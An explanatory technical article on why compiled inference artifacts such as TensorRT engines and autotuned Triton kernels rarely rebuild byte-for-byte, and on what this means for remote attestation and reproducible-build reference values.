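# Reproducibility of compiled inference artifacts such as TensorRT engines and autotuned kernels

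## What compiled inference artifacts are and why their hashes matter

Inference means running a trained neural network to get answers from it. A compiled inference artifact is a file or block of memory that holds the machine code a graphics processor (GPU) uses for inference, along with the results of choices the compiler made. A well-known example is the engine, a file that NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler writes for one network and one kind of GPU.

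A compiled inference artifact is reproducible if someone else can build exactly the same file from the same network and software. Most users have no reason to care about this, but it matters to people who depend on a server run by another party and want to know what it is running. The usual check compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact bytes, with the expected hash. Someone must be able to work out the expected hash, and this often fails with GPU compilers because many of them choose code partly by timing candidates.

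### From weights to machine code

Training a language model with eight billion weights produces a file of those weights, about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a description of how the layers fit together. A software framework uses that description to build a graph, which lists operations such as matrix multiplications, additions and normalizations and records which result feeds which operation. Developers can save the graph as a separate file. PyTorch, a widely used framework, has one disk cache for graphs that its compiler has processed and another for compiled GPU code.

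The graph does not specify how the GPU should carry out each operation. That is determined by the kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU and performs one operation. Many different kernels can multiply the same two matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how kernels differ in the size of the tiles they cut the matrices into, the number of running totals they keep, and whether they split one long sum among several processor cores. Mathematically, they all compute the same product. Some libraries pick a kernel by fixed rules, and others by autotuning, which means timing the candidates on the GPU.

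Kernel source code then goes through two stages of compilation, which NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* illustrates with a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. The first stage turns the source into PTX, an assembly language for an abstract GPU. The second turns PTX into SASS, the machine code of one GPU generation. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) shows both forms of a similar kernel. In PTX the addition is `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2`, which adds two 32-bit numbers and puts the result in a third register. In SASS it becomes `FADD R9, R2, R5`, which takes up sixteen bytes. Eight of those bytes form the hexadecimal word 0x0000000502097221, which contains the register numbers 05, 02 and 09.

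The compiler stores SASS in a file called a cubin, along with symbol tables, debugging information and other sections, so a hash of the cubin covers more than the instructions. Applications usually ship several cubins for different GPUs, along with some PTX, in a container NVIDIA calls a fatbin. If no cubin fits the GPU, the graphics driver compiles the PTX as the program loads and caches the result, as NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains. On recent GPUs, the driver can also adapt a stored cubin to a related GPU model at load time. In both cases, the code that runs may not be in the file the developer shipped.

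Compilers differ in how much of this trail they keep on disk. Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU kernels, keeps nearly all of it. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* lists separate files for two of Triton's own intermediate forms, a third from the general-purpose LLVM compiler, the PTX and the cubin. TensorRT produces a single file, called an engine. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, it holds the model graph, the compiled tactics (TensorRT's word for the implementations it considers for each layer), pointers to any plugins, and almost all the weights. By default, NVIDIA guarantees only that an engine works with the operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. NVIDIA also warns users to treat engines as programs, because the format has no sandbox and loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted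 native code.

### What a remote client checks

Suppose a clinic sends patient notes to a language model on a server run by another company. The company says which model and software it uses, and the clinic wants evidence that this is true.

Modern server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Here, the TEE encloses a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes how, before the guest operating system runs, the processor's security hardware computes a digest of the software it has loaded: the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system and the programs. A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces any file to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file yields an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way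 to construct two files with the same digest. A digest of software or configuration is called a measurement when protected hardware, or software that the hardware has already measured, records it.

The clinic's program now connects and sends a fresh random number, so that the server cannot answer with an old report. The hardware signs a report containing the launch measurement, the random number and whatever short piece of data the software inside the VM has supplied. This signed report is the attestation. Suppose that the software inside the VM hashes the TensorRT engine as it loads it and puts that digest into the report as well. (How far real attestation reaches into the GPU is a separate matter.)

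A verifier on the clinic's side examines the report. The standard names for the roles come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in 2023 by the IETF, the Internet's main standards body. The server is the attester. The clinic is the relying party, which will send its notes only if the verifier accepts the report, and it may run the verifier itself. The processor's manufacturer is the endorser and vouches for the hardware that signs. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's key, then compares each measurement with the expected one, called the reference value.

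Checking the signature requires only the manufacturer's public key, which the manufacturer publishes. For the comparison, the verifier needs a separate reference value for every piece of software in the report, and these values must come from outside the report. A valid signature establishes that the server loaded an engine with a certain digest, but nobody can work backwards from that 256-bit digest to the engine, let alone to the model and compiler that produced it. The IETF document allows reference values to support looser comparisons than equality, such as a minimum version number. Digests can only be checked for equality, because two engines that differ in one instruction have digests as different as those of two unrelated files.

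### Reproducible builds as a source of reference values

The company could tell the clinic which digest to expect. The clinic would then know that the server runs the file the company built, but it would still have to trust the company about what went into the file.

Reproducible builds remove the dependence on the original builder's honesty. By the standard definition, in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the artifacts. The clinic, or an auditor it trusts, can then run the build from the published inputs on its own machine and use the output's hash as the reference value. If the server's digest matches, the server is running what those inputs produce. The rebuilder still relies on its own computer and compiler.

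*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders altered the company's build server so that it inserted extra code into updates of network-management software. The source repository remained clean, and only a forensic examination of the build machines revealed the change. Had the build been reproducible, a rebuild on an uncompromised machine would have exposed the change by producing a different digest. Several independent rebuilders are better than one because, as OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes, they can reach a consensus on a "correct" result and treat any deviation as suspect.

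The protection exists only if somebody rebuilds the program, which requires access to the source and the compiler. Matching the original bytes also takes a lot of engineering, because timestamps, file order, directory paths and uninitialized memory can all change the output. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Hugenroth and colleagues report that 2.0% of the packages in Debian's 2023 release still did not reproduce, down from 6.1% in 2017.

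For GPU code, the main difficulty is defining the "same build environment". The Reproducible Builds project lets the distributor decide which attributes of the environment count, and gives dependency versions, configuration flags and environment variables as examples. One person can record these and another can set them again. An autotuned build also depends on how fast a particular GPU ran each kernel during the build, which can't be set the way a version or flag can.

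### Same bytes, same numbers, acceptable behaviour

A matching digest establishes that two artifacts consist of identical bytes. It doesn't establish that they will produce identical numbers or that the software is fit to use, though people often assume it does. Identical artifacts can produce different numbers because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition, which can vary between runs.

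A computer stores a real number to a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates this with a three-digit decimal format. In that format, 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, does not fit. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit binary format that keeps seven bits after the leading one. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125, and the midpoint between them is 1.00390625. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1.

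- For (a + b) + c, the first addition gives about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- For a + (b + c), the first addition gives 1.0027, which lies below the midpoint and rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which again rounds down to 1.

The exact answer is 1.0043, and neither order produces it. Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The 32-bit format FP32 rounds much more finely, and with these three numbers Yuan and colleagues got the same FP32 result from both orders they compared. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, even FP32 gave different results for different orders.

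Each element of a matrix product is a sum of perhaps thousands of terms, and kernels that divide up the work differently add those terms in different orders, which can change the rounded result slightly. These small differences can change a language model's output when its two most probable next words are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a second run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. The researchers ran one reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together), always selecting the most probable word. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and did not vary in FP32.

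Byte-identical software can still produce different outputs. Horace He requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a 235-billion-parameter model, always taking the most probable token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The software was the same for every request, but the batch size varied with the number of other requests arriving at the same moment, and the kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When He substituted kernels that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. TensorRT engines have a similar limitation. NVIDIA states that a finished engine, apart from two types of layer, returns the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, but that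 the output may change if the input is in a different slot of the batch or is batched with different inputs.

Different bytes can also produce identical numbers. If the assembler had put the sum in register 8 instead of register 9, the `FADD` instruction above would have different bytes but the same result. Cooper and colleagues showed this at a larger scale with matrix kernels in which the shape of the matrices alone determines the order of every addition. The kernels gave bit-identical outputs on three GPU generations (Ampere, Ada and Hopper) in all seven test cases. The machine code cannot have been the same on all three, because Hopper GPUs do not load cubins compiled for Ampere or Ada. NVIDIA's own matrix library, which selects kernels separately for each architecture, did not give matching outputs across all three GPUs in any of the seven cases.

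Neither identical bytes nor matching outputs prove that an artifact behaves acceptably. A server can run exactly the bytes that an auditor rebuilt from public source, and that source can contain a backdoor. Arko and Asad acknowledge this limit in their own system for attesting builds, which proves where software came from, "not software intent". Matching outputs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two artifacts may agree on every input a tester tries and differ on an untested one. A mismatch need not indicate harm, since two honestly built engines for the same model can differ in the last bit of many outputs and work equally well in practice.

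### The missing reference value

In the clinic example, the verifier has a report with a valid signature and the digest of a TensorRT engine. The auditor downloads the same weights, installs the same version of TensorRT, rents the same model of GPU and builds an engine, but its digest does not match the one in the report.

An honest server can easily produce this result. NVIDIA states that noise in the timing measurements, from other GPU work or fluctuating clock speeds, can change which implementation TensorRT selects between builds. Cooper and colleagues measured a similar effect with an autotuner for matrix kernels. When they repeated an identical search on one GPU, the selected configuration changed for one of nine matrix shapes because near-equal candidates swapped ranks. Across three GPU models, the search selected the same configuration for only three of the nine shapes. Such a change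 in one layer is enough to alter the digest of the whole engine.

A tampered engine would also fail to match, so the auditor can't use the digests to tell the two cases apart. The clinic would turn away honest servers if it required a match, and would verify nothing if it accepted any digest. It could ask the company for the expected digest, but then it would again be trusting the company about what is in the file.

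## How TensorRT builds an engine and why two builds differ

To build an engine, TensorRT reads the network, merges layers, lists the tactics that could carry out each layer, times those tactics on the GPU, picks the combination with the lowest total time, and writes the result to a file. The auditor in the clinic example can repeat most of these steps exactly, but not the timing, because the same kernel on the same GPU takes a slightly different time on every run.

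### Reading and simplifying the network

Most developers export a trained model from PyTorch or another framework to ONNX, a common file format for network graphs. TensorRT's parser converts the ONNX file into TensorRT's own description of the network, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls this the primary way to import a model. The developer also writes a configuration for the builder, the part of TensorRT that compiles the network. The configuration limits how much GPU memory the builder may use and sets how long it searches for fast kernels. If the network accepts inputs of different sizes, the configuration also gives the size to tune for. An auditor who has the configuration can copy all these settings.

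The builder then simplifies the network. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, it removes computations that don't affect the output, precomputes constant expressions, and reorders and combines operations. NVIDIA calls combining operations layer fusion. A common case is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Run separately, the convolution kernel writes its output to GPU memory and the ReLU kernel reads it back. A fused kernel applies ReLU before writing anything, which avoids the intermediate write and read and a second kernel launch. NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* lists the patterns the builder looks for. A fused layer's name usually combines the names of its parts, so a matrix multiplication `ip1` and a ReLU layer `relu1` become `ip1 + relu1`.

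Timing noise should not affect the fusion rules, because they match fixed patterns in the graph. Fusion can change the weights, though. When a convolution comes before a layer that only rescales its output, the builder can multiply the scale into the convolution's weights and drop the second layer. An auditor therefore can't count on finding the published weights byte for byte in the engine.

### Timing the tactics

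Each remaining layer may have many tactics. For example, TensorRT can apply a large convolution filter in a single pass, or in two one-dimensional passes that need extra memory for intermediate results. The builder skips any tactic that needs more scratch memory than the configuration allows. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition* lists available memory among the factors that affect which implementations the builder can use. Another program using GPU memory during a build could therefore reduce the number of tactics available.

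The builder then runs each candidate tactic on the GPU, by default at least four times, and averages the timings, according to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*. The timings vary partly because the GPU's clock idles at a low frequency and takes a moment to speed up when work arrives, so the same kernel can appear slower or faster depending on when the builder times it. A second TensorRT build running on the same GPU also disturbs the measurements.

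*Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, by Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, reports two builds of one network in which TensorRT chose different kernels for the same fused layer. The builder timed seven kernels for that layer. In the first build, it chose a kernel that took 0.0432 over one that took 0.0480. In the second build, the same two kernels took 0.0427 and 0.0426, and it chose the other one. (The paper gives the unit as microseconds, but milliseconds would be more realistic for such kernels.) Between the builds, the first kernel's time fell by about 1% and the second's by 11%.

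Averaging reduces timing noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose that single runs of a kernel vary with a standard deviation of 1%, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The average of four runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7%. In about one build out of ten, TensorRT would then choose the slower of two tactics whose true speeds differ by 0.9%.

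### Choosing the combination

Each tactic requires its data in a particular layout, which is the order in which the numbers sit in memory. For instance, a program can store an image one colour channel at a time or keep all the channels of each pixel together. If one layer's output layout does not suit the next layer, TensorRT has to insert a conversion, which takes time. The builder therefore looks for the schedule with the lowest total time for kernels and conversions, which may not use the fastest tactic for every layer.

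Suppose two consecutive layers each have two tactics. For the first layer, tactic A takes 40 microseconds and tactic B takes 42. For the second, tactic C takes 50 and tactic D takes 46. A and C use one layout, B and D use another, and converting between the layouts takes 5 microseconds.

| Schedule | Total time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| A, then C | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| B, then D | 42 + 46 = 88 |
| A, conversion, then D | 40 + 5 + 46 = 91 |
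| B, conversion, then C | 42 + 5 + 50 = 97 |

The builder picks B and D, although A is faster than B. If noise adds 3 microseconds to the measured time of B, the total for B and D rises to 91 and the builder picks A and C instead, so one bad measurement changes both layers.

NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, in the TensorRT 11 documentation, confirms that system noise can affect which implementation TensorRT chooses when timings are similar, and that engines from separate builds will typically not return bit-identical results. Because a finished engine is deterministic for almost all layers, engines that return different results for the same input must also differ as files, so file digests will differ between builds at least as often as outputs do.

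Writing an engine to a file should not add any variation. According to the forum reply, repeated builds of one network are expected to produce different engines, and therefore different files, but it would be unexpected for the same engine to produce different files. The reply is old, but it attributes the differences between engines to the choice of tactics. In another thread, *Trtexec generates different engines when using the same platform/machine*, a TensorRT 7.1.3 user reported getting a different engine on every build from one ONNX model on one computer with a single GPU. The user noticed because the engines gave different results in a later calculation.

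TensorRT 11.1 introduced an optional Global Performance Tuner, which NVIDIA describes as a search over the builder's internal settings that benchmarks candidate engines before selecting one. This adds another round of timing, so noise in the measurements can also affect which engine is selected.

### What the engine file contains

An engine can contain host code, which runs on the CPU, as well as GPU code, the graph and weights. If a developer turns on version compatibility so that an engine works with later versions of TensorRT, the builder adds a copy of the lean runtime, a small version of the TensorRT library, to the engine. Developers can also package plugins, which are custom layers with their own code. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* says that a developer must call `setEngineHostCodeAllowed(true)` to mark either kind of engine as trusted before TensorRT loads it.

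An engine without host code can still be unsafe to load, because NVIDIA's warning about untrusted engines applies to all engines and covers both the GPU and the host. NVIDIA advises users to load only engines they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel, and never engines uploaded by users or downloaded from the public internet. For systems shared by several customers, it recommends building the engine on a trusted host and sending it to the inference machine over a signed channel that checks for changes.

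An engine's digest also doesn't cover all the code that runs with it. By default, the engine file only refers to plugins, whose code is in separate libraries. NVIDIA notes that the lean runtime contains fewer operator implementations than the full one, and that the builder must know in advance which of the two an engine will use. This implies that the TensorRT library contains at least some of the code for the layers. A developer can also strip the weights from an engine and supply them later. To identify everything that runs, a verifier therefore needs digests of the engine, the TensorRT library, any plugin libraries and any separate weights.

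### What strong typing removed from the search

Before version 11.0, the builder could choose number formats as well as kernels. If a developer allowed 16-bit arithmetic without requiring it, the builder would use whichever format ran faster in each layer. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, from the version 10 documentation, warned that two implementations could "even run at different precisions". Timing noise could switch a layer between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic from one build to the next. A 16-bit format rounds thousands of times more coarsely than FP32, so such a switch could affect the output far more than a change in the order of addition.

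Differences in engine size in an earlier study may result from the same freedom. In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues compiled the image classifier ResNet-18 on two NVIDIA boards with GPUs of the same generation. The original model was 44.65 megabytes, while the engine was 22.5 megabytes on one board and 52.49 on the other. Converting the weights from 32 bits to 16 would explain the smaller engine, which is about half the size of the original model. The builder may have kept many weights in 32 bits on the second board, making that engine larger.

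TensorRT 11 supports only strongly typed networks, in which the model fixes the number format of all data passed between layers. NVIDIA's *Migrating from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* says the new version removes all weak typing functions, including the settings that let the builder choose a lower precision. As a result, the builder has fewer candidates to time. NVIDIA offered strong typing as an option in version 10 but warned that it could produce a slower engine.

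The builder still tunes data layouts and selects a kernel for every layer, so it can still change the order in which a layer adds its numbers. Some choice of precision may also remain inside a layer. TensorRT 11 keeps a setting for TF32, a mode in which the GPU rounds 32-bit inputs to about the precision of a 16-bit format before multiplying them. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 10, allowing TF32 did not guarantee its use, because TensorRT could fall back to full FP32 at any time, and the builder chose the precision of the running totals in a matrix multiplication partly for speed. Developers could force FP32 totals by writing the conversion into the model.

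### How often two builds would agree

A small chance of variation in each layer adds up quickly over a network. Suppose a network has 20 layers, and each has two near-tied tactics. In any one build, the builder picks the slightly faster tactic with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, independently for each layer. Two builds agree on a layer if both pick the first tactic or both pick the second:

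0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

They agree on all 20 layers with probability 0.82²⁰, which is about 0.019, or 1.9%. On average they differ in 3.6 layers.

The auditor could keep rebuilding until a digest matched, and a match on the thousandth attempt would be as good as one on the first. The number of rebuilds needed depends on which engine the server has. If the builder picked the more likely tactic in every layer, each rebuild reproduces the engine with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A typical engine has the less likely tactic in two of its 20 layers, and each rebuild then matches with probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.15%. The auditor would need about 670 builds on average, which would take almost five days of GPU time at ten minutes per build, a plausible figure for a large model. If the server's engine has been tampered with, no rebuild will match, so the auditor would have to decide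 when to give up.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the faster tactic won 99% of the time, two builds would agree on all 20 layers with probability 67%. Repeated layers also make agreement more likely, because within a build TensorRT reuses its timings for common layer types when another layer has the same shapes and parameters. A language model often repeats one block dozens of times, so the number of independent choices is closer to the number of distinct layers than to the total. With five distinct layers and the original 90% and 10% probabilities, two builds would agree 37% of the time.

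The layers are also not independent. A clock change or a competing program can disturb many timings in a row, and one wrong timing can change two layers, as in the layout example. This correlation can make full agreement more or less common than the simple calculation predicts, depending on how the disturbances are distributed.

### The IIT Delhi audit

The most detailed published measurements come from two studies by Shafi and colleagues. They used the Jetson Xavier NX and the more powerful Jetson Xavier AGX, small NVIDIA computers for cars, traffic cameras and similar equipment. They built three engines from each trained network on the same board, ran all three on the same images and counted how often each pair disagreed about the most probable label (the top-1 prediction). The table gives the counts for 16-bit engines, with those for 32-bit engines in parentheses.

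| Board and network | Engines 1 and 2 | Engines 2 and 3 | Engines 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NX, ResNet-18 | 105 (87) | 105 (85) | 0 (89) |
| AGX, VGG-16 | 269 (223) | 0 (223) | 269 (0) |
| AGX, Inception | 461 (275) | 296 (161) | 497 (347) |
| AGX, ResNet-18 | 243 (151) | 224 (119) | 183 (95) |

The researchers found that the engines disagreed on 0.1% to 0.8% of predictions. Using FP32 reduced the number of disagreements in most cases, but many remained, so coarse 16-bit rounding cannot be the only cause. Top-5 comparisons, which consider the five most probable labels, showed no mismatches. In a sample of the ResNet-18 disagreements, the two engines' probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007. Two labels were almost tied on these images, as with the near-tied words in a language model.

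The zeros in the table are consistent with the builder choosing among a few alternatives. For 16-bit VGG-16, engine 1 disagreed with each of the other two on 269 images, while engines 2 and 3 agreed on every image. Those two builds probably ended up with the same tactics, or with tactics that give the same results. The Inception network has many more layers, and all three of its engines disagreed with one another. The earlier study counted kernel calls, which showed directly that the choices had changed. One kernel ran nine times in the first Inception engine, eight in the second and six in the third.

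Engines from different boards disagreed somewhat more. Shafi and colleagues compared every ResNet-18 engine from the NX with every one from the AGX and found 359 to 380 differing predictions per pair. For AlexNet, which has only five convolution layers, all nine pairs differed on exactly 422 predictions, as would be expected if the three engines on each board behaved identically.

The disagreement rates probably overstate what a user would see on ordinary photographs. The earlier study reports the same 16-bit counts out of 60,000 predictions, which matches the size of its set of deliberately corrupted images, made with 15 kinds of noise at two strengths. ResNet-18 mislabelled about 47% of these images at the lower strength and 87% at the higher one. Images this hard to classify likely produce more near-ties between labels, so a small rounding difference can change the prediction more often.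 Compilation barely changed overall accuracy. In the later study, the original ResNet-18 and its TensorRT engine both scored 71.96%.

Speed varied more than the labels did. On the AGX, the three ResNet-18 engines took 3.93, 5.34 and 6.21 milliseconds per image, so the slowest took 58% longer than the fastest. The three SqueezeNet engines took between 4.03 and 4.16. Near-tied tactics alone should not produce the ResNet-18 gap, because swapping one tactic for another of almost equal speed hardly changes the total. Either the timings during some builds were badly wrong, or the boards ran under different conditions when the researchers measured the finished engines. They left automatic clock scaling on for these measurements. In nine of the ten networks, latency also rose steadily from the first engine to the third, which random choices would rarely produce. But latencies hardly varied when the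 researchers made each build reuse the same kernel choices, which suggests that tactic selection caused the variation.

The audit also covered AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, two autotuners from the open-source compiler TVM. TensorRT, at least in the version under test, selected from a library of prewritten NVIDIA kernels. The TVM tools generate new kernels and search among them, so their results can vary even more. One fused convolution kernel took 511 microseconds in one AutoScheduler engine and 164 in another. Yet for each image, the three engines built with each tool gave the same label.

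Shafi and colleagues attribute this agreement to a check during tuning, which rejects a kernel if its output differs from that of the unoptimized version by more than a relative tolerance of 0.001. The check limits errors but cannot guarantee identical labels, because a difference within the tolerance can still change the label when two classes have nearly equal scores. The tolerance is about twice the largest relative error from rounding a number to FP16. The result is better read as an observation about three builds of each network.

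No comparable audit of TensorRT 11 seems to have appeared. Nobody can repeat the original audit unchanged on that version, because both Xavier boards have Volta GPUs, which TensorRT stopped supporting after version 10.4. The closest recent measurement is by Cooper and colleagues, who repeated another autotuner's search and got a different choice for one of nine matrix shapes. At that rate, two builds with 20 separately tuned layers would match about 9% of the time, though nine shapes are far too few to establish a rate.

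### Which GPUs and versions can run an engine

An engine contains machine code for a particular GPU architecture, which the builder chose for its speed on one GPU. TensorRT therefore records the GPU's compute capability, a version number for its instruction set and features, and will not load the engine on a GPU with a different compute capability. It only warns about smaller differences, such as the number of processor cores, the size of the cache or the width of the memory bus. For example, an engine built on an RTX 4080 will usually run on an RTX 4090 with a small loss of speed. In 2023, NVIDIA advised developers to build a separate engine for each GPU model for the best performance.

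The TensorRT version must also match, down to the patch and build numbers. NVIDIA's promise of compatibility between minor releases covers the programming interface, not saved engines. After a routine update, a company has to rebuild its engines unless it built them to work across versions, and each rebuild repeats the timing and can produce a different digest.

Developers can relax these limits when they build an engine, usually at some cost in speed.

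| Compatibility mode | Where the engine can run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Later TensorRT versions | Possibly slower; the file includes host code unless the developer leaves it out |
| Same compute capability | Other GPUs with the same compute capability | Possibly slower than a default engine |
| Ampere and later | GPUs from the 2020 Ampere generation onwards | The builder excludes tactics that some of these GPUs cannot run; generally slower than the previous mode |
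| Cross-platform | Windows, after a build on Linux | Speed may differ from a native build; the engine cannot run on the system that built it |

According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, TensorRT 11 can run suitable engines from version 10, and version 10 can run those from version 8, but no other combination of major versions works. The hardware compatibility modes are not available on NVIDIA's platforms for cars and embedded boards.

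Compatibility modes can reduce the number of digests a verifier has to know. A company with several GPU models could run one engine on all of them and publish one reference value instead of one per model. These modes do not make the build more repeatable, because the builder still times its tactics on whichever GPU it is using. By contrast, NVIDIA's *TensorRT-RTX 1.1 Release Notes* indicate that TensorRT-RTX, a related product, can write its engine file on a machine without a GPU.

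TensorRT can reject a prebuilt engine even when devices appear identical. In the forum thread *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, a developer reported that after they shipped prebuilt engines to embedded devices of one type, TensorRT often rejected some of them and compiled new ones on the device. The developer compared the software versions and GPU details and found no difference. On those devices, a reference value for the shipped file would not describe the engine that ran.

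## Kernels compiled when a server starts or runs

The embedded devices that rejected their prebuilt engines compiled new ones after delivery. Popular language-model servers also generate part of their GPU code after the machine boots, but they do so by design, using compilers and kernel source code that ship with them. So a measurement at launch can cover all the installed software and still miss machine code that the GPU runs.

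### Before deployment, at start-up or during a request

A developer who compiles before deployment can include the resulting file, such as a TensorRT engine, in the confidential VM's image. A launch measurement that covers the whole image then covers that file too. An auditor may be unable to regenerate the file, but its digest stays the same for as long as the server uses it.

If the server compiles its kernels at start-up, the launch measurement is complete before the kernels exist, so it can cover the compiler, the kernel source and the settings, but not the compiled kernels. If a company starts ten servers from one image with autotuning on, all ten report the same launch measurement, but some may run different kernels. Software inside the VM could hash the new kernels and add the digests to a later report, but the verifier would again have no reference values for them.

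Some programs also compile during a request, when they have no suitable kernel for the input's shape. PyTorch's compiler attaches conditions called guards to the code it generates, for example that an input has 512 rows, and normally compiles again when a call violates them. A report that covers every kernel on the server can therefore be out of date a minute later. The clinic's own request could trigger a compilation, so the kernel that processes the patient notes might not exist yet when the verifier checks the report.

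A server that finds compiled kernels cached from an earlier run loads them instead of compiling them again. Two servers with the same image may therefore behave differently if one has a full cache and the other an empty one. If the cache is outside the image, both servers have the same launch measurement.

### How torch.compile produces a kernel

`torch.compile` is PyTorch's compiler for models written in ordinary Python. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, turns it on by default. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* page uses server logs to trace a run with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

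The process starts with graph capture, in which a component called Dynamo traces the Python function that computes the model's output, along with the functions it calls, and records the operations as a graph. In the Llama example, Dynamo traced 13 source files, ten from vLLM and three from PyTorch. Most shapes in the graph are fixed because they belong to the weights. The number of tokens in a batch is left as a variable, so the same compiled code can handle batches of different sizes.

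vLLM then cuts the graph at each attention operation, the step that relates a token to earlier tokens, and leaves attention to separate kernels. For this model, 17 pieces remain. The 15 in the middle are identical, so the compiler only has to process three distinct pieces.

Another component, Inductor, turns each piece into a Python file, which typically contains the source code of new Triton kernels and calls to existing libraries. For matrix multiplication, the file calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, by default, but Inductor can also write and tune its own Triton kernel.

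In vLLM, tuning starts when a developer asks for code specialized to particular batch sizes, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. All shapes are then known, and Inductor can time different versions of a kernel. The versions differ mainly in tile size, which is the part of the output matrix that one group of threads computes at a time, and in the number of warps, which are sets of 32 threads that execute together. vLLM's log shows ten candidates for multiplying an 8 × 2048 matrix by a 2048 × 3072 matrix. These are the five fastest:

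| Candidate | Tile (rows × columns) | Terms added per step | Warps | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `triton_mm_4` | 16 × 32 | 128 | 2 | 0.0130 |
| `triton_mm_8` | 16 × 64 | 128 | 4 | 0.0134 |
| `triton_mm_12` | 16 × 128 | 128 | 4 | 0.0148 |
| cuBLAS | chosen by the library | – | – | 0.0160 |
| `triton_mm_16` | 16 × 128 | 64 | 8 | 0.0165 |

The fastest candidate covers the 3,072 output columns with 96 tiles, and the runner-up with 48. Their times differ by 0.4 microseconds, or about 3%, so a small disturbance during tuning could reverse their order and change the compiled kernel's bytes. The kernel's results might not change, because both candidates process the 2,048 terms of each sum 128 at a time. Compiling the candidates took 7.6 seconds, and timing them took another 2.0.

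Triton first compiles kernel source into its own intermediate form, in which one operation applies to a whole tile, and then into a second form that assigns the data to warps and threads. LLVM turns the result into PTX, and NVIDIA's assembler turns the PTX into machine code (SASS) and stores it in a cubin. The final machine code is therefore on disk before the driver loads it.

By default, Triton saves the files for each kernel in a separate directory under `~/.triton/cache`. The directory's name comes from a hash of the inputs, including the kernel source, the Triton version, the type of GPU and the compiler options, so the name does not identify the compiled bytes. Red Hat describes a setting that keeps only the binary and a metadata file, which takes up to about 77% less space but leaves an auditor without the PTX. Another setting lets a developer replace the code from a compilation stage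 with a hand-edited version, and Triton checks for this version before it looks in the cache.

Operators have good reason to keep these caches because they shorten start-up. Red Hat's graph for an attention benchmark shows 3 seconds with a full cache and 10 seconds without one, although the accompanying text reports only about a 30% improvement in start-up time.

### Compilation in vLLM

vLLM guarantees that `torch.compile` finishes before the server accepts requests, because a compilation in the middle of service would hold up every user. vLLM also leaves the tuning for specific batch sizes off by default, since it can take from seconds to minutes. In a default installation, timing noise should therefore not affect the matrix kernels in the compiled graph. Kernels from other sources may still be tuned separately. For example, the author of a Triton kernel can add a `@triton.autotune` line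 that makes Triton time several configurations.

The guarantee also applies only to code from `torch.compile`. The compiled graph leaves out the internals of attention, the last matrix multiplication (which scores every possible next token), and sampling (which picks one of those tokens). According to vLLM's *Environment Variables*, the server samples with a kernel library called FlashInfer by default if the GPU supports it. In the forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user posted a log in which vLLM's engine process tried to compile FlashInfer's sampling code from source and write the result to `~/.cache/flashinfer`. The compilation failed because the compiler could not find a CUDA header file. With a complete CUDA installation, it would presumably have succeeded without the user noticing.

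vLLM also records CUDA graphs at start-up for a range of batch sizes. A CUDA graph is a sequence of kernel launches that the GPU can replay with little work by the CPU. These recordings are in memory, so a digest of the files in vLLM's cache would not cover them.

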